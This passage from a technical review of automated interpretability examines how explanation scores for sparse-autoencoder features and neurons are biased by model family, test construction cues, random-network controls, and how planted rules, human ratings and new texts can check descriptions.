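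The averages for Apertus-8B were 0.151, 0.205, 0.459, 0.085 and −0.128, nearly the same values in the same order. If luck affected each feature separately, most of it would cancel out in an average over 239 Pythia features or 159 Apertus features. The pattern suggests that something about each draw affected all features, perhaps the ranks of the chosen texts within the top 100. Part of the draw effect may therefore be avoidable, although *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* does not discuss the pattern. Removing that part would not make the individual rankings reliable, because the top ten features for simulation in one draw overlapped with those in another no more than chance would predict.

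One Pythia feature's simulation score varied even when its description stayed the same. In three of the five draws, Gemini Flash described the feature as "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions". The simulation scores for those draws were 0.251, 0.729 and −0.008, while the detection score stayed at 0.650. Because the explainer, scorer and wording were the same each time, the difference must come mainly from the texts used in the test. A comparison of model families therefore has to use identical texts for every pair of models. In the comparison of Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini, both explainers at least received the same examples.

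The researchers also repeated their paraphrase test with GPT-4o-mini as the paraphraser and Gemini Flash still as the scorer. If Gemini's paraphrases preserved an interpretation specific to Gemini, scores should be less stable with GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases. The ICC fell from 0.860 to 0.797 for simulation and from 0.650 to 0.459 for purity, but rose from 0.824 to 0.868 for detection and from 0.240 to 0.328 for fuzzing. The confidence intervals overlap in all four cases. The researchers also conclude that feature rankings are more stable with Gemini's paraphrases. That comparison is unreliable because the ranking figures they give for Gemini repeat their Apertus-8B results, while the ICCs are for Pythia-160M.

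### One explainer with three simulators

The opposite experiment keeps the explanations fixed and changes the simulator. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* used 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's public release, along with GPT-4's explanations and the original test texts. It compared GPT-4's published predictions with those of two other simulators. One was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a list of permitted answers instead of generating text. Jev rated each token on a ten-level scale. The other was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model given OpenAI's prompt for predicting the activations on all of a text's tokens in one pass.

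GPT-4's average score when simulating from its own explanations was 0.160. On the same explanations, Jev averaged 0.197 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 256 of the 400 neurons. Llama averaged 0.125 and scored higher than GPT-4 on 182 neurons, which is too close to half to establish a difference. The average of the two other simulators is 0.161, almost exactly GPT-4's own score. The apparent family effect is negative when GPT-4 is compared with Jev (−0.037) and positive when it is compared with Llama (+0.035), as it would be if the simulators' skill were driving the results.

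Jev's developer discloses neither its architecture nor its training data, so Jev may not be independent of OpenAI's models. It could also have trained on OpenAI's release, which has been public since 2023 and contains the correct activations.

A second test in the paper gives a rough check for memorisation. It used the activations of 49 GPT-2 Small features on new excerpts of web text, so no model could have been trained on those activations. Jev scored 0.331 and Llama 0.194, which is 59% of Jev's score, compared with 63% on OpenAI's neurons. If memorised answers accounted for most of Jev's lead, the gap should have narrowed on the new excerpts. But the two tests use different features and different kinds of text, and the second did not include GPT-4.

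There is also the question of what Jev did better. Because the simulation score pools all tokens, a simulator can earn it in two ways. It can predict which texts contain more activity overall, or which tokens within a text are the active ones. The paper separates these with the identity

$$r=\underbrace{\eta\hat\eta\,r_b}_{\text{between texts}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)}\;r_w}_{\text{within texts}}$$

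Here $r_w$ is the correlation between activations and predictions after subtracting each text's average from both, and $r_b$ is the correlation between those averages. The share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts is $\eta^2$, and $\hat\eta^2$ is the same share for the predictions.

The between-text part accounts for 0.027 of Jev's 0.037 lead, and the within-text part for 0.010. Jev separated the texts more sharply than GPT-4 did, with a $\hat\eta$ of 0.393 against 0.296. This helps in a test that mixes top-activating texts with random ones, but rules that don't use the explanation can exploit the same difference. The within-text correlation is a better guide to how well each simulator applied the description to particular words, and Jev led there too, by 0.165 to 0.143.

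Which model scores higher also depends on other choices. With rank correlation in place of the usual correlation, GPT-4 scored 0.083 and Jev 0.074, which is not a clear difference. When Jev used a four-level scale instead of ten levels, GPT-4 was significantly ahead in rank correlation, by 0.016. Jev also read the whole text before rating each token, whereas GPT-4 saw only the text up to that token. Restricting Jev in the same way had little effect, lowering its score on 100 neurons from 0.185 to 0.182.

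The paper also recomputes scores from fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, where different models scored the same features of GPT-2 Small. It uses balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on active and inactive examples. Over 500 features, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 0.864 and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.812. On a separate set of 50 features, Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 0.858, Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.841 and Llama 0.790. The two Gemini models scored closer to each other than to Llama, which could reflect either a shared family trait or a similar level of skill. Separating these explanations would require testing the same scorers on descriptions from explainers in both families. Even then, the results could be affected by clues to the answer in these items that are unrelated to the descriptions.

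Such comparisons need many features, because one feature rarely gives a clear answer. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* had Jev score all 105 stored explanations of the 49 GPT-2 Small features, most of which had two explanations. It then split each feature's test texts in half and checked whether the same explanation scored best on both halves. The best-scoring explanation differed between halves for 25% of features on one set of texts and 31% on another. With two explanations, guessing would produce a different result about half the time. Showing that one explainer described a particular feature better than another would therefore usually take more than the ten or so texts that the common tests provide.

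### Larger and smaller models in each role

In 2023, Bills and colleagues ran separate experiments varying the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. They also had human contractors write and score explanations. Changing only a model's size alters its ability but keeps its family the same. The size experiments therefore cannot reveal a family bonus, though they can show how large the differences in $q$ and $k$ are likely to be.

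Later results suggest that these differences matter. According to the literature review in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, larger explainers produced better descriptions and higher scores in both Paulo and colleagues' work and FADE, a 2025 framework for diagnosing why feature descriptions fail. In Paulo and colleagues' work, smaller scorers gave lower detection and fuzzing scores. FADE's results also depended on the scorer, the prompt's design, and whether the prompt included worked examples. A pipeline that uses one very capable model in both roles would therefore score well even if using the same model family added nothing to the score, and replacing only its scorer with a smaller model from another family would probably lower the score.

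Size matters less for some kinds of scorer. Paulo and colleagues also tested an embedding model, which converts a description and a passage into lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. A good description should be more similar to passages that activate the feature than to passages that do not. Replacing their 400-million-parameter embedding model with a 7-billion-parameter one did not significantly improve the scores, though they say they did not investigate the approach thoroughly. A small embedding model from another developer could therefore serve as a second scorer that takes little compute, although some of its learned associations between words might still match the explainer's.

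### Descriptions that no language model wrote

Another way to break the link between explainer and scorer is to produce the description without a language model. Bills and colleagues tried this with baselines that explain a neuron through token weights or a token lookup. *Explanations that Transfer* (Bouchacourt and Brison, 2026) applies a similar idea to medical search. Its SAE works on embeddings of whole queries and documents, so each feature has one value per text instead of one per token. The paper describes features in three ways: with excerpts from texts that activate them, with words selected by TF-IDF, and with a topic written by a language model. TF-IDF gives a high weight to words that are frequent in the chosen texts and rare elsewhere. A scorer then uses the description to predict whether the feature will be active on a given text. The evaluation includes five document collections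 that the SAE was not trained on.

A word list chosen by a formula doesn't have any model family's habits of phrasing, so it can help set an upper limit on the family bonus. Suppose a scorer does only 0.02 better with descriptions from a related language model than with word lists. If the descriptions are at least as informative as the lists, the bonus is at most 0.02. That assumption may fail, because a list of ten words can contain details that a short topic leaves out, and this extra information could offset a larger bonus.

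The scorer still has to interpret the words. In one of Bouchacourt and Brison's examples, a feature labelled "kidney stones" is strongly active on a passage that begins with "Urolithiasis", the medical term for the condition. To predict this from the words "kidney" and "stones" alone, a scorer would need to know the medical term or infer the subject from the rest of the passage. Word lists also describe topics better than grammatical patterns. A list containing "stop" and "don't" would not show that the two have to occur together, or which of them the feature is active on.

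### Explainers related to the subject model

An explainer may also score higher because it is related to the subject model rather than to the scorer, and then the higher score can reflect real knowledge. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can learn to describe its own features better than other models can, an ability they call privileged access.

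The researchers trained several explainers on Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features from the subject model, Llama 3.1 8B. Each explainer received a feature's direction in the subject model's internal space, inserted into the prompt as if it were a token, instead of example texts. Explainers with a different internal structure needed a projection, a learned conversion from the subject model's vectors to their own. The test used 1,550 features held out of the training data and also full activation vectors, which differ from anything in that data.

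The team measured the results in two ways. A language-model judge compared each new description of an SAE feature with the one on Neuronpedia, and a simulator predicted activations from it. The main results, on a scale where 100 is perfect, were:

| Explainer | Judge, SAE features | Simulator, SAE features | Simulator, full activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 44.6 | 49.3 |
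| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, random initial projection | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 |

The subject model described itself much better than Qwen did, and on full activations it also beat the far larger Llama 70B. The earlier Llama 3 8B did about as well as the subject model, so an explainer does not have to be the same model to do well. Li and colleagues found that explainers more similar to the subject model did better.

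A simulator related to Llama might favour descriptions by Llama models. For all the explainers, Li and colleagues used a simulator trained for the task on Neuronpedia's descriptions and excerpts of web text, following an earlier method by the research group Transluce. The explainers had also trained on Neuronpedia's descriptions, which should have made their phrasing more alike.

The two versions of Llama 70B provide better evidence against an explanation based on phrasing. They use the same base language model and train on the same descriptions, differing only in how their projection was initialized. Pre-training the projection to match the two models' internal vectors raised the simulator score from 39.5 to 45.2 on SAE features and from 12.6 to 33.8 on full activations. We would expect gains of that size from better access to the feature, but not from a simulator's preference for Llama's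 phrasing.

The comparison with Qwen is less clear because Qwen also started with a random projection. It scored slightly higher than Llama 70B did with a random projection, despite belonging to another family. Some of Qwen's deficit relative to the subject model may therefore come from the projection rather than a lack of self-knowledge.

These results also show that changing the scorer can reverse the order of two explainers. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored higher than Llama 70B with the pre-trained projection under the judge (77.1 to 74.1), but lower under the simulator (42.7 to 45.2). The judge's score measures similarity to an existing description, while the simulator's measures correct predictions. The existing descriptions were imperfect by the simulator's measure, scoring 43.3, which was lower than several explainers trained to reproduce them.

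An explainer has this kind of privileged access only if it receives the subject model's internal vectors, as it does in *SAEExplainer*. In the standard pipeline, the explainer receives only text and activation values, which any model can process. If a model scores unusually high in this pipeline when it explains and simulates its own features, direct access to its internals cannot be the reason.

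## Scores obtained without a meaningful explanation

An explanation score can be high for reasons unrelated to either model's family. Researchers can check for this by rerunning the test without the explanation or with another feature's explanation. If the score barely changes, the original score isn't evidence that the explanation was good. Researchers can also explain the features of a network with random weights. Those explanations may be accurate too, but they can't describe anything the network learned, because it was never trained.

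*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* recommends reporting every score beside that of the best explanation-free rule on the same items. Such a rule predicts a feature's activity from how the test was constructed, using cues such as a token's position, and ignores both the explanation and the words of the text. Under this standard, a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if the scorer beats the rule with the real explanation and does no better than the rule with a shuffled one (an explanation that belongs to a different feature).

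### How cropping and marking reveal the answer

Neuronpedia stores the results of runs of the fuzzing test, the yes/no test on marked tokens. The study examined 1,001 of these runs, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 Small. The scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B in all but one run.

For each active example, the software cuts out 17 tokens around the feature's strongest activation, so the strongest token is at the centre (ninth) 91.3% of the time. The software then marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's maximum, which nearly always includes the centre. An inactive excerpt has no activations to mark, so the software chooses positions with a random number generator. But it restarts the generator from the same seed each time, so it marks the same positions in all of a feature's inactive excerpts, and these hardly ever include the centre.

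A rule that answers "yes" whenever the centre token has a mark reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979. The language models, given the explanation and the text, reached 0.838. The rule did better than Gemini on 312 runs and worse on 59, and better than Llama on 437 and worse on 23.

The number of marks is almost as revealing. The software gives each inactive excerpt a number of marks equal to the average number of active tokens in the active excerpts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens, which fall below the 30% threshold and get no mark in the active excerpts. Inactive excerpts therefore have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for active ones. A rule that uses only the number of marks scores 0.969.

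These figures rely on marks that the study rebuilt from the scoring software's current code, because Neuronpedia's stored runs do not include them. The study also had to infer which version of the software had produced the runs. A wrong guess about the seed would change only the positions of the marks in inactive excerpts. If those positions were uniformly random, 3.6 marks among 17 tokens would fall on the centre about a fifth of the time, and the centre rule's expected score would drop to 0.880. That is still above 0.838, but the rule would beat the language model on only 523 of the 1,001 runs. The result for the number of marks is safer because it doesn't depend on their positions.

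Other versions of the test give the answer away differently:

| Fuzzing items | Rule | Rule's balanced accuracy | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | Centre token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 Small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Centre token has a mark | 0.552 | 0.794 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
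| Current EleutherAI software | One fixed position has no mark | 0.978 | not tested |

The Gemma runs use 127-token excerpts in which the peak can fall anywhere, so the centre rule fails but the count still works. These runs cover only 12 features. EleutherAI's current software, delphi, no longer centres its excerpts by default, but it always marks the same position in inactive excerpts. SAEBench centres its excerpts, but it uses detection and shows them without marks, so these rules cannot be applied.

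None of this means that the language models used the marks as a shortcut. They would have scored much higher if they had followed the centre rule. The best evidence that they didn't follow it comes from a separate set of 50 features, on the few items where the rule gives the wrong answer. Three scorers accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active examples with an unmarked centre, and all three rejected the five inactive examples with a marked centre. It is less clear whether the scorers responded to the number of marks, because their accuracy on a feature rose somewhat with the count rule's accuracy on it (rank correlations of about 0.3).

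The marks could be made uninformative quite easily. For any rule that uses only the marks,

$$\mathrm{BA}\le \tfrac12\,(1+\mathrm{TV})$$

where BA is balanced accuracy and TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the patterns of marks on active and inactive excerpts differ. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the software copied each inactive excerpt's marks from a randomly chosen active excerpt of the same feature and length, TV would be 0 and every such rule would be reduced to guessing. The study derives this remedy but does not try it out.

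### Simulation scores without a description

In the tests that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL neurons, each neuron's five top-activating texts come first. A rule that predicts activity on every token of those five texts and none elsewhere had an average correlation of 0.227 over 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4. The rule scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the neurons, though the researcher devised it after seeing the data.

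GPT-4's simulator was not given the order of the texts, so it could not have used this rule. The comparison still casts doubt on the score, because the rule cannot distinguish one word from another within a text but outscores a simulator that had a description of the neuron. A predictor given each text's true average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would score 0.288. A simulator can therefore get a respectable score by identifying which texts are on the right topic, although this hardly tests what the description says about particular tokens.

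Centred excerpts make simulation even easier. On Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, a rule that predicts activity only on the centre token scores 0.732 over the 500 features. The same rule scores 0.720 on 49 of the features in the separate set of 50. Given the explanations, Jev, the commercial model from the comparison of simulators, scored only 0.478 on those 49 features, and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.386.

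A trained model can learn to exploit centred excerpts. In the study, a small network learned from 360 features to predict which tokens are active, given the explanation and the excerpt. It scored 0.526 on held-out features. The same network trained without explanations scored 0.438, or 83% as much. Some of that score may come from learning which words tend to activate features in general, but position clearly mattered, because the score of the network trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on excerpts that were not centred.

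### Shuffled explanations on natural text

Those uncentred excerpts came from the web-text test that also served as a rough check for memorisation. For each of the 49 features, the researcher cut 64-token windows, usually five with the feature's peak at a random position and five chosen at random. The centre rule scores 0.003 on these windows. Even the best single position, chosen with the answers known, scores only 0.015.

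Shuffling the explanations cut Jev's average score from 0.331 to 0.013, and Jev did better with the right explanation on 46 of the 49 features. The average for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.194 to 0.019. So the explanations contain information about the features, and two simulators from different developers can use it. Most of Jev's score (0.285 of the 0.331) came from predicting which tokens within a window were active, which is what the explanations are for. The evidence for Llama is weaker, because a rule that uses the true activations to pick the best position for each feature scores 0.171, and Llama beat it on only 25 of the 49 features.

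However, the shuffled control cannot detect a private reading, because it tests whether a score depends on the explanation, not whether other readers would interpret the explanation the same way. The related simulator that reads "stop commands" as the explainer meant it scores 1.00 and would score about zero with a description of some other feature, so it passes the control. An outside reader still scores only 0.67 with the same explanation.

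### Whether the cues change the ranking of features

If a cue raised every feature's score by the same amount, researchers could still use the scores to compare features. The study tested this with Jev on the 49 features, using a decision rule written before the analysis. Under this rule, the ranking would count as harmed if Jev's scores on the centred excerpts followed the centre rule's scores more closely than they followed Jev's own scores on natural text.

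The rank correlation was 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the natural-text scores. Scores were lower on natural text for 44 of the 49 features, falling on average from 0.478 to 0.331. The windows also differ in length and in the share of inactive text, so the centring may not account for the whole drop.

This is only mildly reassuring. When the researcher tried the decision rule on artificial rankings that mixed the two influences, it detected harm only once the centre rule's weight reached 0.6, so a moderate reshuffling of the features could have gone unnoticed. The test also used only one simulator and one SAE.

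### Networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, then on versions of the same models with random weights, and kept the explanation step for both. In one version they used the weights from before training. In others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output.

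For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen features and then scored its own descriptions by fuzzing. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a scorer rates a random active example above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random versions overlapped. Heap and colleagues found broadly similar results with detection, which uses no marks. In smaller models, the random versions scored relatively worse.

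In a control experiment, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same word looked different every time it appeared. Scores were close to chance. This suggests that random networks do so well because a word always enters the network as the same vector. Even random weights will turn that vector into a fairly consistent pattern, and an SAE can dedicate a feature to that pattern. The control also makes it unlikely that Llama was getting its score from the marks. If the way the fuzzing items were built had been enough to produce high scores, the noise features should have scored high too.

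The examples that Heap and colleagues print fit this account. In the random networks, one feature is active on "papers", another on "small" and another on "tasks". To measure how far a feature depends on a single token, they computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its top examples. A feature that is active on only one token has an entropy of zero. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. In the random networks entropy tended to be lower, and features with higher entropy generally had worse scores. The measure is crude, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. EleutherAI's "stop" feature, for instance, would have an entropy of zero, even though it depends on a negation earlier in the sentence.

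Some interpretability researchers thought the result was better evidence about scoring than about SAEs. Commenters in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum discussion of the paper's first version, pointed out that single-token features are the easiest kind to explain, and one attributed the similar scores to problems with the evaluation. They also noted that Anthropic had tested a one-layer model with random weights in 2023. Anthropic found many single-token features in that model and could make little sense of the rest. According to Heap and colleagues, interpretability scores in that work did distinguish the trained model from the random one.

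The objection is a fair defence of SAEs, but it doesn't change the finding about scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that trained models have richer features, not that such features are absent. The scores in random networks aren't necessarily inflated, either. If a feature is active on "papers" and is described that way, a reader from any model family will predict its activity well. The description then deserves its high score, but the score isn't evidence that the model learned anything.

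### SAEs with random parts

Researchers can also keep part of an SAE random while using a trained language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding some of the SAEs' weights at or near their random starting values. One baseline froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. Another froze the decoder weights, which give each feature's direction in the model's internal space. A looser version let these directions move but kept each one's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

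The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so it is unclear whether the difference is real. Karvonen and colleagues had already noted that it is often hard to tell SAE designs apart using automated interpretability.

"Random" means less here than in Heap and colleagues' experiment, because the activations come from a trained model and have plenty of structure for a partly random SAE to pick up. The soft constraint also lets a direction keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start while having a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start, since $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$. In a space with thousands of dimensions, 0.6 is a strong resemblance, so the softer baseline may have learned a good deal. The fully fixed versions are harder to explain this way, although the parts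 that were free to train could still adapt.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues scored the features of an untrained, randomly initialised SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with Gemini Flash as both explainer and simulator. The correlations were "markedly worse" than for trained SAEs, so the scores did distinguish the two, but the average was still clearly above zero. Real patterns in the model's activations, the reuse of the explainer's own texts in the test, and agreement between two copies of Gemini Flash could all have contributed. Scoring the same features with shuffled explanations would have shown how much of the average depended on the descriptions, but not how much came from Gemini Flash interpreting its own wording.

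### Testing the feature without an explanation

Without a description, two related models have no wording to share. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, the evaluator sees five short excerpts with some tokens marked. Four excerpts activate the feature, and the evaluator has to find the one that does not. That excerpt has about as many marked tokens as the others, at random positions, so counting marks helps little. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

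The paper's two authors took the test themselves on 56 features from a small language model and were right 65% of the time on average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores for the same features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The authors mostly found the features easier than Claude did, which suggests Claude was not relying on patterns people cannot see.

Among the five language models tested, a difference in ability affected the correlation between two models' scores far more than a shared family did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ 32B come from four developers, yet the correlations between their scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.91. The lowest correlation between any two models, 0.58, was between the two Llamas. Llama 3.1 8B was right only 27% of the time, so its scores were mostly noise.

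The intruder test also gives some support to ordinary explanation scores. Across the 56 features, human results had a correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores and 0.50 with detection scores, so these scores partly reflect whether a person can see a pattern in the examples. Using the intruder test alongside them could help locate a failure. If people easily find the intruder but the explanation scores badly, the feature has a visible pattern and the fault probably lies with the description or the scorer.

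Intruder detection cannot show that a pattern was learned, since four excerpts with "papers" marked would be as easy to recognise if they came from a random network as from a trained one. It also never uses a description, so it can't be used to distinguish a clear description from an unclear one such as "stop commands".

### Why a scorer from another family would not help

Changing the scorer does not make an uninformative test informative. If centred excerpts raise scores by 0.1 for every model, a Llama scorer using GPT-4's explanations gains the same 0.1 as GPT-4 does. In the simplified sum used earlier, that 0.1 is part of the constant, so it cancels when we subtract one pair's score from another's. A comparison between model families would therefore not reveal the problem, even though every score the researchers publish still includes the extra 0.1.

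Some scorers may also gain more than others from the items themselves. Most of Jev's lead over GPT-4 on OpenAI's neurons came from telling active texts from inactive ones, the same distinction that the sequence-order rule exploits. Such a difference would look like skill, or like a family bonus if the better scorer were related to the explainer. Any comparison of model families therefore needs to include explanation-free rules and shuffled explanations, tested on the same items and for every pair of models.

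## Tests with known answers, new texts and interventions

Comparisons with rules that use no explanation and with shuffled explanations can show that a score depends on the description. The description may still be wrong, or clear only to related models. To check it, researchers can plant a known rule in advance, test the description with people or on new texts, or change the feature and see what the subject model does.

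### Rules that researchers plant

Bills and colleagues chose the rule for each of their neuron puzzles, so the correct answer does not depend on the explainer or the simulator. If both models overlook a condition in the rule, anyone who knows the rule can see that the description lacks it, and can write a text for which the rule and the description give different answers. With a real neuron, a researcher would have to come across such a text. There were only 19 puzzles. A person also attempted them, as a human baseline.

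*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to more than 2,000 artificial functions. Some do arithmetic or edit strings, while others look up facts or measure how closely a word relates to a concept. The language model under test cannot see how a function works, so it has to try inputs, look at the outputs, and write a description.

One function measures how closely a word relates to road transport. GPT-4 tried various words and got 0.98 for "car", 0.95 for "motorcycle" and 0.13 for "train". It concluded that the function responds to ground transportation vehicles, which wrongly includes trains. Anyone who knows the planted rule can see this error, even if the test contains no trains.

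The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Descriptions tended to capture overall behaviour but miss local exceptions, such as a function that returns a country's capital unless the country is in South America. A test on typical inputs would miss these exceptions too, so Schwettmann and colleagues included two exceptional cases among the ten test items for such functions, though a description that omits the exception can still match the function on the other eight.

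The method of checking also made a large difference. On string functions, GPT-4 succeeded 82% of the time when a language model matched its descriptions to examples, but 23% of the time when the researchers ran its code and required exact outputs. Code can fail on a detail that the description gets right, so the figures are not directly comparable. But Schwettmann and colleagues note that vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions can still pass the matching test.

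Planted rules are not always independent of language models. For the functions about concepts and facts, Vicuna-13B, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, produces the outputs, and another fine-tuned copy of Vicuna judges the descriptions. If Vicuna misclassified some words as road transport, for example, the function and the judge could share the error. The researchers therefore checked the concept functions against human word lists. The functions' outputs averaged 0.85 for words that people associated with a concept and 0.08 for unrelated words. The judge's decisions also correlated highly with people's. Llama 2, one of the models under test, is related to Vicuna but scored well below GPT-4, so any advantage from that relationship was too small to change their order.

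A bigger limitation is that planted rules can be put into words from the start, which may not be true of real features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* points out that researchers can directly check whether each feature represents a single concept only if they already know which concepts belong to which features. Otherwise, the evidence depends on the explainer, the evaluator, the test texts and how finely the researchers divide up concepts.

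### Published explanations as an answer key

Researchers can also test whether an automated system reproduces explanations that human experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tried this on circuits, groups of model components that carry out a task together. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 designed and ran its own experiments on each component, and GPT-5 compared the agent's conclusions with human explanations for six tasks. The agent appeared competitive with the experts, but it did no better overall than a simpler system in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

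The published labels used as correct answers were not always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one component of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", meaning that it mainly attends to the token before the current one. Haklay and colleagues tested it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that described this component accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published label.

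An agent could also get the right answer without analysing anything. Claude Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one task, and it could guess other findings from superficial cues. Memorisation could affect feature explanations too. If an explainer and a scorer from different developers had both been trained on OpenAI's public explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons, their agreement would look like independent support. Models could also memorise the answers to puzzles that are published with them. Researchers can avoid this by generating new functions, which is easy with a procedural benchmark such as *FIND*.

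Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no answer key, based on the idea that components with the same role should be interchangeable. They call this a first step and acknowledge that it does not solve every problem they found.

### What human readers can check

Human readers can test more directly whether a description makes sense outside a model family. Bills and colleagues found that GPT-4's explanations were worse than people's. If GPT-4 ran the simulations for both sets, any bonus for reading its own phrasing would have favoured its own explanations, so people's real lead would be larger than the measured one.

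That lead may not hold for newer models. Paulo and colleagues found that explanations by Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about as well as explanations by a person. When the two models scored the same explanations, their fuzzing and detection scores fell in similar ranges, but Claude's simulation scores were higher on average. Llama was usually the explainer in this work, so scoring its own explanations gave it no visible advantage, although Claude may simply have been the better simulator.

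The same study asked people to rate 81 feature descriptions against at least five texts each, on a four-point scale from unrelated to an accurate description of the active tokens. The rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The scores therefore partly reflect how well a description seems to fit, but agreement about the ranking does not rule out inflated scores.

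People, like models, can fail to notice that a description is too broad if they see only texts that activate the feature. Also showing them other texts would take more work, and rating even 81 features took 700 judgements.

Some descriptions have no single correct reading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, give the example "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which could include or exclude question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the similarly vague phrase "related to". If two people make different predictions from such a description, neither is necessarily wrong, and their disagreement is evidence that the description is unclear.

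Huang and colleagues suggest using a formal language, such as a programming language, to avoid this ambiguity. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) comes closer to this by describing features in a structured language, but in some of its tests a language model still rates how well each text matches the description.

### Checking the limits of a description

Huang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's explanations on new texts. They counted roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with explanation scores of at least 0.8 and sampled 300 of them. They checked whether each neuron was active on everything its explanation covered and on nothing else.

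First, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one. On average, the neurons were active on 64% of these, which is the explanations' precision. The researchers then searched a large body of text for words that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. The explanations covered 50% on average, which is their recall. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56, compared with zero when the researchers paired explanations with random neurons.

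One neuron was explained as "days of the week", but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original test used only a few excerpts, so it could easily have missed both errors.

This test is stricter than OpenAI's because it counts any activation above zero, including a neuron's faint response to an unrelated word, even if the explanation correctly describes the neuron's strong responses. The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original explanation scores, but this is weak evidence about explanation scores in general, since every neuron in the sample had already scored at least 0.8.

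The test found many errors even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both came from OpenAI, so a related model can produce texts that refute an explanation. The search for activating words avoids relying on a model to suggest exceptions, because the neuron's activity determines which texts come up. GPT-3.5 still decided what each explanation covered, but the researchers checked the data by hand, found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and removed incorrect or ambiguous ones.

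### Texts written from the description

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, include a measure called clarity that works without any predictions of activity. GPT-4o-mini writes texts that fit a description, and the subject model processes them along with randomly chosen ordinary texts. Clarity is

$$C=\left|\,2P(a_c>a_n)-1\,\right|$$

where $a_c$ is the feature's activation on a generated text and $a_n$ is its activation on an ordinary one. A clarity of 1 means that the two sets of activations are completely separate. It is 0 if a generated text is as likely to produce a lower activation as a higher one. Taking the absolute value lets the measure include neurons whose activation falls when a concept is present.

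Testing a feature on new texts written from its description can expose descriptions that are too broad. For example, one feature is active on "under someone's belt", but its description is "belt". The description did well when a language model rated natural texts for the concept "belt", because the texts that activated the feature contained the word. Its clarity score was low because texts written from the description did not reliably activate the feature.

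Clarity scores also give some evidence about model families. GPT-4o-mini wrote the test texts for descriptions by several explainers. Its own descriptions averaged 0.58, Llama 3.3 70B's averaged 0.54, and GPT-4o's averaged 0.61. GPT-4o-mini's descriptions may have scored higher than Llama's because they were better or because GPT-4o-mini understood its own wording. The two models' descriptions had equal averages on the two measures based on ratings of natural texts.

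*SAEExplainer* scores a candidate description $e$ by the highest activation among the texts that a language model writes from it:

$$s(e)=\max_{t\in T_e} a_t$$

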